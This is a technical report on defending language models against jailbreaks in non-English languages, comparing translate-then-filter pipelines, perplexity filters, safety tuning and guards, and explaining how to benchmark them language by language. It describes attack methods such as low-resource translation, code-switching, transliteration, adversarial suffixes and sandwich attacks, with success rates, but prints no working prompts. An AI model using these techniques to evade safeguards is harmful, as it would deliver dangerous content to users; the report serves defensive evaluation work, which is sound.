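# Defending language models against jailbreaks in non-English languages: translation, perplexity filters and safety tuning compared

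## Why a change of language can defeat a model's safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer the same request in Zulu or Bengali. To defend against this, people who run services on these models can translate each prompt into English and judge the translation, block text to which a language model assigns low probability, train the model further on attacks in many languages, or add a classifier that runs on the original text. In this report, the protected model is the model that answers the user, and a guard is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe.

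The weakness became widely known in 2023. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests and measured GPT-4's attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that obtain a harmful answer. The rate rose from under 1% in English to 79% when an attacker could try four low-resource languages on each request. Around the same time, Deng and colleagues found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource languages, even when users had no hostile intent, a result that *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) restates. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested in both studies.

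### Capability without refusal

A language model acquires its abilities and learns to refuse requests at different stages of training. In pretraining it learns to predict text in many languages, much of it from the web. The text is split into tokens, which range from whole words to single bytes, so most models can take in any written language. The model learns to refuse later, from a much smaller set of safety examples, most of them in English. This later training carries over only partly to other languages. Yong and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization", because the model's abilities extend to a language that its safety training doesn't cover.

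Models may fail to refuse harmful requests in lower-resource languages even when they recognise them as harmful. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that models' internal activations already separate harmful from harmless requests in these languages, but this separation fails to trigger a refusal. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) cites behavioural evidence from Ajayi and colleagues that models could sometimes recognise harmful content in African languages but did not consistently refuse to write it. If this account is right, a defence inside the model requires less new learning than the size of the safety gap between languages implies, because the model mainly needs to connect its existing ability to recognise harm to its existing refusal behaviour.

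A model can also appear safe in a language because it barely understands it. When Yong and colleagues put harmful requests to GPT-4 in Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of the replies were nonsensical or unclear, and the attack success rate stayed well below the 53% they measured in Zulu. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that switching from English to Yoruba raised the attack success rate from 18% to 41% for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it by 35 points for Aya 101, a multilingual open model, because Aya 101 understood very little Yoruba. A model is therefore vulnerable in languages that it understands well enough to give useful answers but that its safety training barely covers. A new model version with better Yoruba could become vulnerable in that language without any change in its safety training.

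### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language has little text available for training models, however many people speak it. Bengali is often classed as low-resource, although it is one of the most widely spoken languages in the world. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) follows Deng and colleagues in counting a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Afrikaans and Kiswahili (Swahili) each make up 0.0095%, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%.

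Studies differ in how they classify languages by resources. Yong and colleagues put Bengali in the middle tier and Arabic in the top one, whereas several later studies class Bengali as low-resource and Arabic as medium. An average over "low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages from one paper to the next. A language's share of web text also doesn't determine how a model will behave in it. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have equal shares, but Google Translate handled Afrikaans clearly better in Marx and Dunaiski's tests, and most of the models they attacked in longer conversations gave harmful replies in Afrikaans nearly as often as in English.

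Within one family of languages, model safety can still fall steadily as the amount of available text falls. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study of 12 Indic languages that found this pattern.

### How large the gap is now

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, give the most useful side-by-side figures. They tested six models in ten languages on two standard sets of harmful requests, 200 from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, and had GPT-4o label each answer safe, unsafe or invalid. They then repeated the test with two kinds of jailbreak, one that rewrites the request as a formal logical expression and another that surrounds it with rules discouraging refusal and adds a machine-optimised string. The table gives part of their HarmBench results, with the second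 kind of jailbreak in the right-hand columns.

| Attack success rate (%) | English, plain | Turkish, plain | Bengali, plain | Telugu, plain | English, jailbreak | Turkish, jailbreak | Bengali, jailbreak | Telugu, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 82.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 99.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 58.0 |
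| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 | 99.5 | 94.5 | 88.0 | 71.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 46.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 49.5 | 47.5 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 81.5 |

On plain requests, the two commercial models varied little across languages. GPT-4o ranged from 3% in German to 8% in Bengali, and Sonnet 4's worst rate was 6%, in English and Swahili. The open-weight models varied widely, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 6% in English to 54% in Bengali. Results on AdvBench were similar. GPT-4o stayed below 1% in every language, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from under 2% in English to 52% in Bengali.

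Jailbreak prompts changed this order. Both Qwen models and the smaller Llama gave unsafe answers to nearly all English requests and to fewer in Telugu. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave unsafe answers to 15% of requests in English and 82% in Bengali. Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English but did so for 45% of requests in Chinese, a language with abundant training text. High-resource languages were often no safer than low-resource ones, and no language was the safest across models and attacks.

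Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow convoluted instructions better in languages they know well, which helps the attacker. Part of the explanation may also be that the attack prompts suit English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared English and Korean versions of the same national-security attacks on 14 models, and the Korean versions scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale of harm. When they removed the jailbreak wording and asked directly, the gap shrank for closed models and reversed for open ones. Atil and colleagues also did not count invalid answers as unsafe, so a garbled reply in Telugu lowers the rate of unsafe answers just as a refusal does.

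Later measurements confirm that the safety gap between low-resource and high-resource languages depends heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues reran Deng's MultiJail benchmark, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, on 13 models. Overall, 24.5% of answers in low-resource languages were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that chance could explain. The gap was within half a percentage point of zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but it was 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B.

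Some models are most vulnerable to jailbreaks in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers from 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models, and 22 of the configurations failed most often in English. This count makes the pattern look more widespread than it is, because many configurations are the same model with different randomness settings, and 16 of the 22 are Grok. Attacks on Grok succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, and checking for answers that only showed incomprehension changed its rates by less than one percentage point.

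Measurements of the gap differ widely even for a single model. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 75 HarmBench requests and got no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Its Bengali figure was 10.7%, a fifth of the 54% that Atil and colleagues report for the same model. The two tests used different selections of requests and different automatic judges, a small guard model in one and GPT-4o in the other. Both found the model less safe in Bengali and Swahili than in English on plain requests, but their results don't give an operator a single percentage to plan around. The gap can also reverse. With the jailbreak prompts in the table, the same model was less safe in English than in Bengali or Telugu. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* also reports a lower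 attack success rate for it in Yoruba than in English, and attributes this to poor comprehension of Yoruba.

The length of a conversation can matter more than its language. Marx and Dunaiski tested older commercial models from five developers. They found that translating a single request into an African language did little to elicit harmful replies, while conversations of several turns elicited them far more often, including in English.

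Developers' own reports on newer models give little detail about individual languages. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with that model in September 2026, pools the results for Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and includes no low-resource language. Without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), 94.67% of answers to harmful requests were harmless. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer site, the share was 99.53%, and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, rose from 0% to 0.34%. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives multilingual safety only as a change from the previous model. An operator whose users write in Swahili or Telugu can learn almost nothing about those users from either document.

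### Three kinds of input

A defence that stops one kind of multilingual attack can be useless against another, so it helps to keep three inputs apart.

A fluent harmful request in another language uses ordinary words and grammar, so it can be recognised only by its meaning. Stopping it requires translating the text, reading it in the original, or training the protected model to refuse in that language. Such requests are also cheap to produce. In 2023, Yong and colleagues paid two cents per 1,000 characters for translation.

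Attackers sometimes use mixed-language text, or code-switching, which combines two or more languages in one passage. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, cited by Marx and Dunaiski, GPT-4 gave harmful answers 40% of the time when individual words in the requests were randomly put into different languages. Millions of bilingual people also write this way every day, so defenders cannot simply block it. A translation system that expects one source language per text may handle such input badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, lists a related trick called transliteration, in which the attacker writes a language in a script other than its usual one.

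An adversarial suffix is a machine-optimised string, usually gibberish, that an attacker adds to a harmful request to defeat refusal. A perplexity filter can detect this gibberish because it blocks text whose perplexity is above a chosen value. Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average surprise per token under a language model, so less expected text has higher perplexity. The model that computes it, called the scoring model, need not be the protected model. If the scoring model predicts Swahili text well, the filter won't detect a fluent harmful request in Swahili.

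Attackers can combine these inputs. The jailbreak prompts in the right-hand columns of the table each contained a request in one of the languages, readable instructions and an optimised string, so most of the text passed to a filter tuned only to gibberish would have been legible.

### Where a defence can act

Some defences check the prompt before it reaches the protected model. These include perplexity filters, guards that read the original language, and translate-then-filter, which translates the prompt into English and has an English guard judge the translation. Blocking a prompt at this stage saves the computation needed to generate an answer. These defences are measured by recall, the share of harmful prompts they catch, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they wrongly flag. However, a prompt can look harmless by itself. In the multi-turn conversations that Marx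 and Dunaiski tested, the harmful aim often emerged only over several messages, and a filter that judges each message separately would find little to flag.

A second option is to change the protected model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adversarial tuning trains the model further on attack prompts paired with safe answers, and Deng and colleagues tried a version of it in several languages. It adds no extra step when the model answers a user, but it requires access to the weights or to a tuning service from the model's developer. A model tuned to refuse more attacks may also refuse more ordinary questions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes an alternative that leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's internal activations as it runs, so that its existing harm signal leads to refusal more often.

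The last chance to intervene is after the model has written its response. A guard at this point checks what the user would receive, however the attacker disguised the request. Atil and colleagues trained small classifiers for this purpose. The guard can also let through a harmless reply to a harmful prompt that the model misunderstood. However, the operator pays to generate the full answer even if the guard blocks it, and can't show the text word by word as it is generated. The guard must also work in the language of the answer, which may differ from that of the prompt.

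## How to test a defence language by language

A defence that works in English and Spanish may fail in Hausa, so it needs a separate test in each language. For a filter or a guard, the tester collects harmful and harmless prompts in the language and has speakers check the labels. The tester then sets the threshold so that the defence flags a fixed share of the harmless prompts, such as 2%, and measures its recall on the harmful ones. An adversarially tuned model has no such threshold, so the tester reports its attack success rate and over-refusal together. Public benchmarks supply many of the prompts, but each has gaps that limit what testers can conclude from it.

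### Translated, adapted and native prompts

Most multilingual test prompts are machine-translated from English. This is cheap and gives every language the same prompts, which makes results easy to compare. But translation can spoil a prompt, even when people do it. Human translators produced MultiJail, and when native speakers rated all 945 of its Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts for Zhang and colleagues, they found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems. In one of these, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", so a model that answered it would have done nothing wrong.

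Poor translation can also make a model look safer than it is. In Marx and Dunaiski's experiments, jailbreak rates with native speakers were 12% higher in isiXhosa and 313% higher in isiZulu than with automated translation. Better wording may not explain the whole rise, because the speakers also adapted their approach to the model's replies.

Even a good translation keeps the names, institutions and slang of the English original, which cultural adaptation replaces with local ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, did this for 60 languages. They removed the harmful words from 200 HarmBench requests, translated the remaining templates, and filled the gaps with generic harmful terms, local harmful terms or harmless ones. Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, gave no unsafe answers to the English originals, but gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts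 and 11.9% of the adapted ones. Only one of the eight models they list gave unsafe answers to more adapted HarmBench prompts than translated ones. Adapted prompts are therefore not harder for models to handle safely on average, although some failures appeared only with local terms.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for four African languages. To build the LoDNA dataset, the researchers took an English collection of questions that a model should decline to answer and used Google Translate to translate it into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then adapted them to local usage. The researchers took the direction that separates harmful from harmless English prompts in a model's activations, and measured how much of it reappeared in each language. Less than 10%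 reappeared for every model and language except Llama 3.1 8B in Swahili, where about 27% did for literal prompts and 28% for adapted ones. Changing the language removed most of the signal, and adapting the prompts made little further difference. The study covers only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its harmless African-language prompts came from general text collections, so part of the measured loss may reflect differences in subject and style.

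Two other benchmarks cover African languages with more human involvement. *TukaBench* (2026) contains attack prompts that people wrote in English and the team translated and adapted into seven languages. It excludes prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused, which makes the set harder but ties it to one model's weaknesses. *AfriGuard* (2026) contains safe and unsafe prompts in ten languages, with human evaluation between production stages.

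Native prompts, written directly in the target language, avoid traces of English. But they have no exact counterparts in other languages, so a low score in Korean may only mean that the Korean prompts were harder. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) notes this imbalance, but also cites evidence that translated benchmarks agree less with human evaluations than localised ones do. One of the remedies in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (2020) is to write the test in a language other than English, then translate it into English and the other languages. A tester concerned with Swahili would have Swahili speakers write the prompts and use the English translations for comparison.

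### Why machine-translated tests favour translation defences

Testing translate-then-filter on prompts machine-translated from English overstates how well it works. Translation systems tend to choose words and sentence patterns close to the English, which a second system can easily translate back. A real user's slang, spelling mistakes and idioms are much harder to translate. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (2019) found that translated source text inflates the scores of translation systems, especially for language pairs that machines translate less well. The bias is therefore likely to be worst in low-resource languages.

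Some datasets are biased towards translate-then-filter defences by the way they are built. For *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) translated safety data into eight languages, translated it back into English, and kept an item only if an English guard gave the same label to the original and the back-translation. This filter removes translation errors, as intended, but it also removes the prompts on which translation would cause a translate-then-filter defence to fail. A defence with the same translator and guard would therefore score the same on the remaining prompts as the guard does on their English originals.

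Guards trained on translated text can gain a similar advantage. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn the quirks of translated training data and then score too well on benchmarks with the same quirks. For *PolyGuard* (2025), Kumar, Jain and colleagues trained one guard on translated data and another on real conversations. The first scored 85 and the second 65 on the paper's translated benchmark, but both scored about 75 on a collection of other multilingual tests. The two training sets also covered different kinds of harm, which may account for part of the gap.

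A tester can expose the bias by including prompts that never existed in English and reporting their results separately.

### Harmless prompts

Each language in a test needs its own harmless prompts. A defence that blocks everything has perfect recall, and if every Hausa prompt in the test is harmful, a guard that treats Hausa itself as a sign of attack will also look perfect on Hausa.

Recall doesn't show how often a guard flags harmless prompts. In *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one small guard caught 46% of plain harmful prompts but also flagged 46% of harmless ones, so its verdicts gave no information about which prompts were harmful. Protected models with the same rate of unsafe answers can also differ in how often they refuse harmless prompts. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3.5 27B each gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of translated HarmBench prompts,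 but GPT-OSS refused 31.8% of the matching harmless prompts and Qwen only 3.5%.

Pairing harmful prompts with harmless ones that share most of their wording shows whether a defence reacts to intent or to alarming words. These pairs are a poor measure of how often the defence will wrongly block ordinary users. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on an open guard, separates false positives on these borderline prompts from false positives on everyday ones. A tester needs both sets, and the everyday set should resemble real traffic in the language, including mixed-language messages and informal spelling.

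### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

Many guards produce a score and block when it exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. A lower threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so two defences are comparable only when their false positive rates are equal. The tester sets the threshold on some of the harmless prompts and confirms the false positive rate on others. If the service will use one threshold for all languages, the tester should also report the false positive rate at that threshold in each language. For a guard that only outputs "safe" or "unsafe", the tester can report recall and the false positive rate but can't adjust them.

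The right false positive rate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its defence has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful prompts and wrongly flags 19,980 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its flags are correct. The second column of the table repeats the calculation for a small language community where the false positive rate is 20%.

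| | Whole service | Small language community |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful prompts (0.1%) | 1,000 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 20% |
| Harmful prompts caught (90%) | 900 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 19,980 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.3% | 0.45% |

In the small community, fewer than one flag in 220 is a real attack. If errors are independent, a person who sends ten harmless prompts a day has an 89% chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 18% at the 2% rate. This barely changes the service's overall false positive rate, which is 2.18% if these 10,000 prompts are part of the million and everyone else has the 2% rate.

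If *b* is the share of prompts that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). For half the flags to be correct in the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. The 0.1% share of attacks is only an illustration. Attackers may favour a language because its defences are weak, so an operator should estimate the share separately for each language.

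The calculation also shows why F1, the score most guard papers report, is a poor guide to live use. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct), so it changes with the proportion of harmful prompts. The defence in the example would have an F1 of 94% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but about 8% on the service's traffic.

Averages over languages also hide failures. A defence with 95% recall in nine languages and 30% in a tenth averages 88.5%. Averaging within resource tiers doesn't solve this, and studies disagree about which languages belong in each tier. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), for instance, puts Swahili in the middle tier.

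Small samples add uncertainty. Five wrong flags among 250 harmless prompts give a rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.6%. With 20 wrong flags among 1,000 prompts, the range narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%. Confirming a rate below 0.09% would take about 3,300 harmless prompts without a single wrong flag. Attack success rates need the same caution. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* reports a rate of 24% for one category of requests in Yoruba, but that figure is based on six answers, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

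### What the main benchmarks measure

| Benchmark | Source | Languages | Origin of the prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelSafe | Zhao and colleagues | 13 settings | Language models wrote them in each language | Matched |
| PolyGuardPrompts | Kumar and colleagues | 17 | GPT-4o translated an English test | Included |
| MSafeTemp | Neuwinger and colleagues | 60 | Translated templates with generic or local terms | Matched |
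| Minionese | Ifebi and colleagues | 18 | Google Translate, with four kinds of alteration | Matched |
| MultiJail | Deng and colleagues | 10 | Human translators | None intended |

For BabelSafe, GPT-5 extracted safety rules from 17 laws and policy documents in their original languages. Language models then wrote prompts that break each rule and similar ones that respect it. The benchmark has about 51,000 items, 20,000 of them for testing, but covers no low-resource language. Its "refined" prompts disguise the harmful aim in professional or bureaucratic language, and many guards fail to detect it. PolyGuard's recall, for instance, fell from 67% on plain prompts to 21% on refined ones. These figures don't measure protection against ordinary jailbreaks, because many of the rules concern matters such as missing human oversight or undisclosed AI content, and most of the guards judged the prompts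 without seeing the rule.

PolyGuardPrompts contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and responses and takes its labels from the English originals. Kumar and colleagues had three people judge each of 50 items per language, drawn from both their training and test data. The majority labels for the English and translated versions had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so translation rarely changed the verdict. Individual annotators often disagreed about what was harmful, with an alpha of only 0.46.

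*Minionese* (2026) varies the form of the attack as well as the language. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra paired 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with harmless versions and altered each in four ways, which gave 55,440 prompts. The alterations were plain translation; code-switching, in which only the words that make the prompt harmful change language; transliteration into another script; and translation into the target language, back into English and into the target language again.

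Which languages were vulnerable depended on how the prompts were altered. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain translation had an attack success rate of about 8% in the high-resource tier and 100% in Yoruba. Transliteration succeeded 99% of the time in Korean on Llama, but never in Yoruba on two other small models. Code-switched Yoruba prompts succeeded 82% of the time on Llama. On another model, Aya Expanse 8B, the extra round of translation raised the success rate in Korean from 14% to 51%. A test with only plain translations would have missed most of this. But all the prompts came from Google Translate, and the authors acknowledge that its errors may have affected the results, particularly for transliteration.

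### Separating the causes of failure

An attack success rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be weak everywhere, the language may be difficult for it, or one prompt may behave oddly in that language. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. They put MultiJail's 315 prompts to every model configuration ten times in each language, and fitted this equation:

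P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the difficulty that the language adds to all prompts is γ, and the remaining difficulty specific to that prompt in that language is τ. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. To distinguish γ from τ, the researchers used the 40 prompts that behaved most consistently across languages as anchors and assumed that τ was close to zero for most of the others.

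After adjustment for the general effect of each language, 44% of the non-anchor prompts were still harder in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although severe mistranslations accounted for some extreme values. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a slur specific to the United States.

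This method is mainly useful to testers for finding prompts that need inspection, but it doesn't produce a definitive list. When the researchers replaced English with other reference languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps shared an average of 38% of their combined entries.

### Wrong labels

Benchmarks contain harmless prompts labelled harmful and harmful prompts labelled harmless. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate the 315 MultiJail prompts, which are all supposed to be harmful, and it classified 45 as benign or mostly harmless. One of the 45 asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A helpful answer to that prompt counts as a successful attack and raises the model's attack success rate.

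Harmless labels can be even less reliable. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed part of MSafeTemp and endorsed 91% of its harmful labels but only 65% of its harmless ones. If the experts were right, a perfect guard would appear to have a false positive rate of 35% on prompts like these. Each label in BabelSafe required at least four of five language models to agree, but individual human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6% of the time. Human agreement ranged from 88.1% for plain prompts to 72.6% for responses, which the researchers deliberately made borderline.

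Label errors limit how accurately a test can measure a defence's error rate. A tester can't verify a 2% false positive rate if 5% of the prompts labelled harmless are really harmful. Speakers should therefore recheck the prompts that a defence appears to get wrong, along with a random sample of those it appears to get right. Rechecking only the apparent errors can only improve the defence's score. HaloGuard's developers report that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to miss were mislabelled in the benchmark. This is plausible given the error rates elsewhere, but checking only the misses can't reveal wrong labels that raised the guard's score.

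### Judges outside English

Tests of a protected model also need a judge, usually another language model, to decide whether each answer is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of two people on 300 answers. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 to 0.83 overall and 0.96 in English. Native speakers read the answers in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the team used Google Translate for other languages, so the comparison is weakest for Swahili and Javanese. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study in 28 languages in which model judges had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions.

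The definition of success can matter more than the judge's accuracy. Ifebi and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the judge did not classify the answer as a refusal, and by that measure every plain Yoruba prompt succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* counted only answers that a guard labelled unsafe, and found five to eight out of 75 for the same model in Yoruba. The prompts and translation systems also differed, but the first definition counts a rambling or irrelevant answer as a success, while the second usually does not.

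Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase, rather than use model judges, which they considered unreliable in the four languages they studied. The probability averaged about 1% for both literal and adapted prompts. This method misses refusals that use unexpected words or another language, and a model that writes poor Twi will assign a low probability to a Twi refusal regardless of its safety training.

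Another option is to translate answers into English before judging them, as Ifebi and colleagues did, though they warn that this may bias results in the lowest-resource languages. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) describes a check for whether a judge favours translated text. The tester shows the judge a human-written answer and a back-translated one in both orders, and counts how often it prefers the back-translated one both times. Translation is especially risky when the defence under test also translates. If the defence and the judge rely on the same translation system, a mistranslation that hides harm from the defence can also hide it from the judge, and the test will record a miss as a success. Speakers of the language should therefore read a random sample of the original answers, including some that the judge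 called safe.

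## Building a translate-then-filter pipeline

A translate-then-filter pipeline lets an operator use a guard trained mainly on English, without collecting harmful examples in every language users speak. The pipeline identifies the prompt's language, chooses a route, splits text that mixes languages, translates it, classifies it, and blocks or passes the prompt. Errors in early steps affect later ones, so even an excellent guard can fail on a prompt that reaches it untranslated or badly translated. X-Guard (2025), an open-source moderation system, performs the steps from language identification through classification for 132 languages.

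### Identifying the language

Most language identifiers are small classifiers that look at words and short sequences of letters. According to *OpenLID-v3* (2026), those built on the text-classification library fastText have become the standard choice for sorting large text collections because they are fast and work well in many languages. GlotLID has labels for more than 2,000 languages, while version 2 of OpenLID has 189 and is trained only on data with permissive licences. X-Guard uses an older library, langdetect, which supports 55 languages according to PyPI's *langdetect 1.0.7* page. Langdetect therefore has no label for at least 77 of the languages that X-Guard translates, including Maithili.

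A language identifier that doesn't cover a language must give text in it some other label, often that of a closely related language. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a method for building web-text collections, cites GlotLID's wide coverage as a protection against this error. GlotLID also has an "undetermined" label for scripts it doesn't support, and separate labels for noise such as wrongly decoded files. A pipeline can use these labels to divert doubtful text instead of translating it from the wrong language.

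Language identifiers do worse on ordinary web text than on the clean sentences in most tests. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, had native speakers label web text in 109 languages and ran eight identifiers on it. GlotLID's average F1 over the 96 languages it covered was 68.6, compared with 96.5 on professionally translated sentences. CLD2, an older and much faster identifier, scored 79.3 but covered only 68 languages. When the researchers combined all their test sets and kept only the 76 languages that seven of the identifiers share, GlotLID led with 91.6 and CLD2 followed with 84.7.

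A general language model is a poor substitute for a dedicated language identifier. On a smaller sample of the same data, GPT-5 scored close to GlotLID in the 76 shared languages (91.8 against 93.5) but much lower in African languages (66.6 against 90.6), and it used vastly more computation.

The language identifier with the best average score may not be the best one for a particular language. In a small test for *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), langdetect scored highest on Somali, although its lead over GlotLID could be due to chance. GlotLID mislabelled 11 of the 40 Somali texts as other African languages, such as Oromo and Wolof. The standard fastText identifier recognised only three of the 40. An operator should therefore compare identifiers on real messages in each language it serves.

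Those messages should include informal ones. Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025), in *DIVERS-Bench*, found that GlotLID's F1 fell from 93.3 on professionally translated sentences to 71.8 on tweets. The tweets covered only eight languages, so rare languages don't explain the drop.

### Choosing a route

The pipeline sends English prompts straight to the guard and all others to the translator. If the language identifier mislabels an English prompt, the pipeline only makes a needless translation. Mislabeling a foreign prompt as English is worse, because the guard then receives text it may not be able to classify correctly. A prompt should therefore skip translation only when the identifier labels it English with very high confidence.

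Some languages are especially likely to be misclassified as English. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used a fast identifier to remove stray English lines from their data, they had to exempt Scottish Gaelic, Irish, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona, because it labeled too many lines in these languages as English. A service with many Shona speakers could translate every message from them, regardless of the identifier's output.

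Language identification is also unreliable for very short messages. The same researchers dropped lines of fewer than 10 characters because identifying their language was often meaningless. In a chat, the pipeline can join a short message to the ones before it and identify the language of the combined text.

Mistaking one foreign language for another matters when the translation model requires the source language as an input, as mBART and NLLB do. A general language model can translate without it, so an operator could skip language identification and have the model translate every message into English. This removes one source of error, but the model must then process English prompts too.

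The operator also has to decide how to handle prompts in languages the translator doesn't cover. Letting them through unchecked gives attackers an obvious way in, while blocking them all shuts out everyone who speaks those languages. A guard that reads the original text is a better fallback, provided the operator has tested it in that language.

### Splitting mixed-language text

X-Guard splits a prompt at sentence boundaries and, when necessary, into groups of words whose size depends on the length of the text. It identifies the language of each piece, joins neighbouring pieces in the same language to give the translator more context, and translates each resulting passage separately. Its developers built this step to counter the "sandwich attack", in which a harmful question in one language sits between harmless questions in others.

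The method is much less suited to people who switch languages within a sentence. Ojo and colleagues ran language identifiers on naturally code-switched sentences from ten language pairs and checked whether each identifier's top two predictions were the two languages present. The best result was 16%, for OpenLID on Basque and Spanish, and no identifier reached 1% on English and Hindi. The identifiers found at least one of the languages far more often, with a strong bias towards dominant languages such as English. A mostly English message with a few Hindi words may therefore reach the guard with the Hindi untranslated. In one of the alterations Ifebi and colleagues tested, the few words in the second language were the ones that made the request harmful.

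A general language model can avoid this problem by translating the whole message into English without first finding the boundaries between languages. The operator still needs to test it on real mixed-language messages. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) states that its translation step handles code-mixed prompts, but it breaks down its multilingual results only by single languages.

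The pipeline should rejoin the translated pieces before passing them to the guard, because a harmful request spread over several sentences can look harmless in each one.

### Choosing a translator

A dedicated translation model such as NLLB or mBART-50 only translates, and is small enough for operators to run on their own hardware. A general language model handles slang and text that mixes languages better, but it may refuse to translate harmful text, or may follow instructions in the prompt instead of translating them. A third option is a general model further trained on translation.

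Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, compared all three kinds of translation model in a study of toxic comments in 17 languages. The best translation pipeline used GPT-4o in nine languages, Llama 3.1 8B in six and a version of Llama tuned for translation in two. NLLB, the only dedicated translation model they tried, was never the best, and its usefulness depended more on how much text was available in a language. But in five of the six languages where plain Llama was best, even the best pipeline did worse than chance. The evidence for general models therefore comes mostly from GPT-4o in languages with plenty of text.

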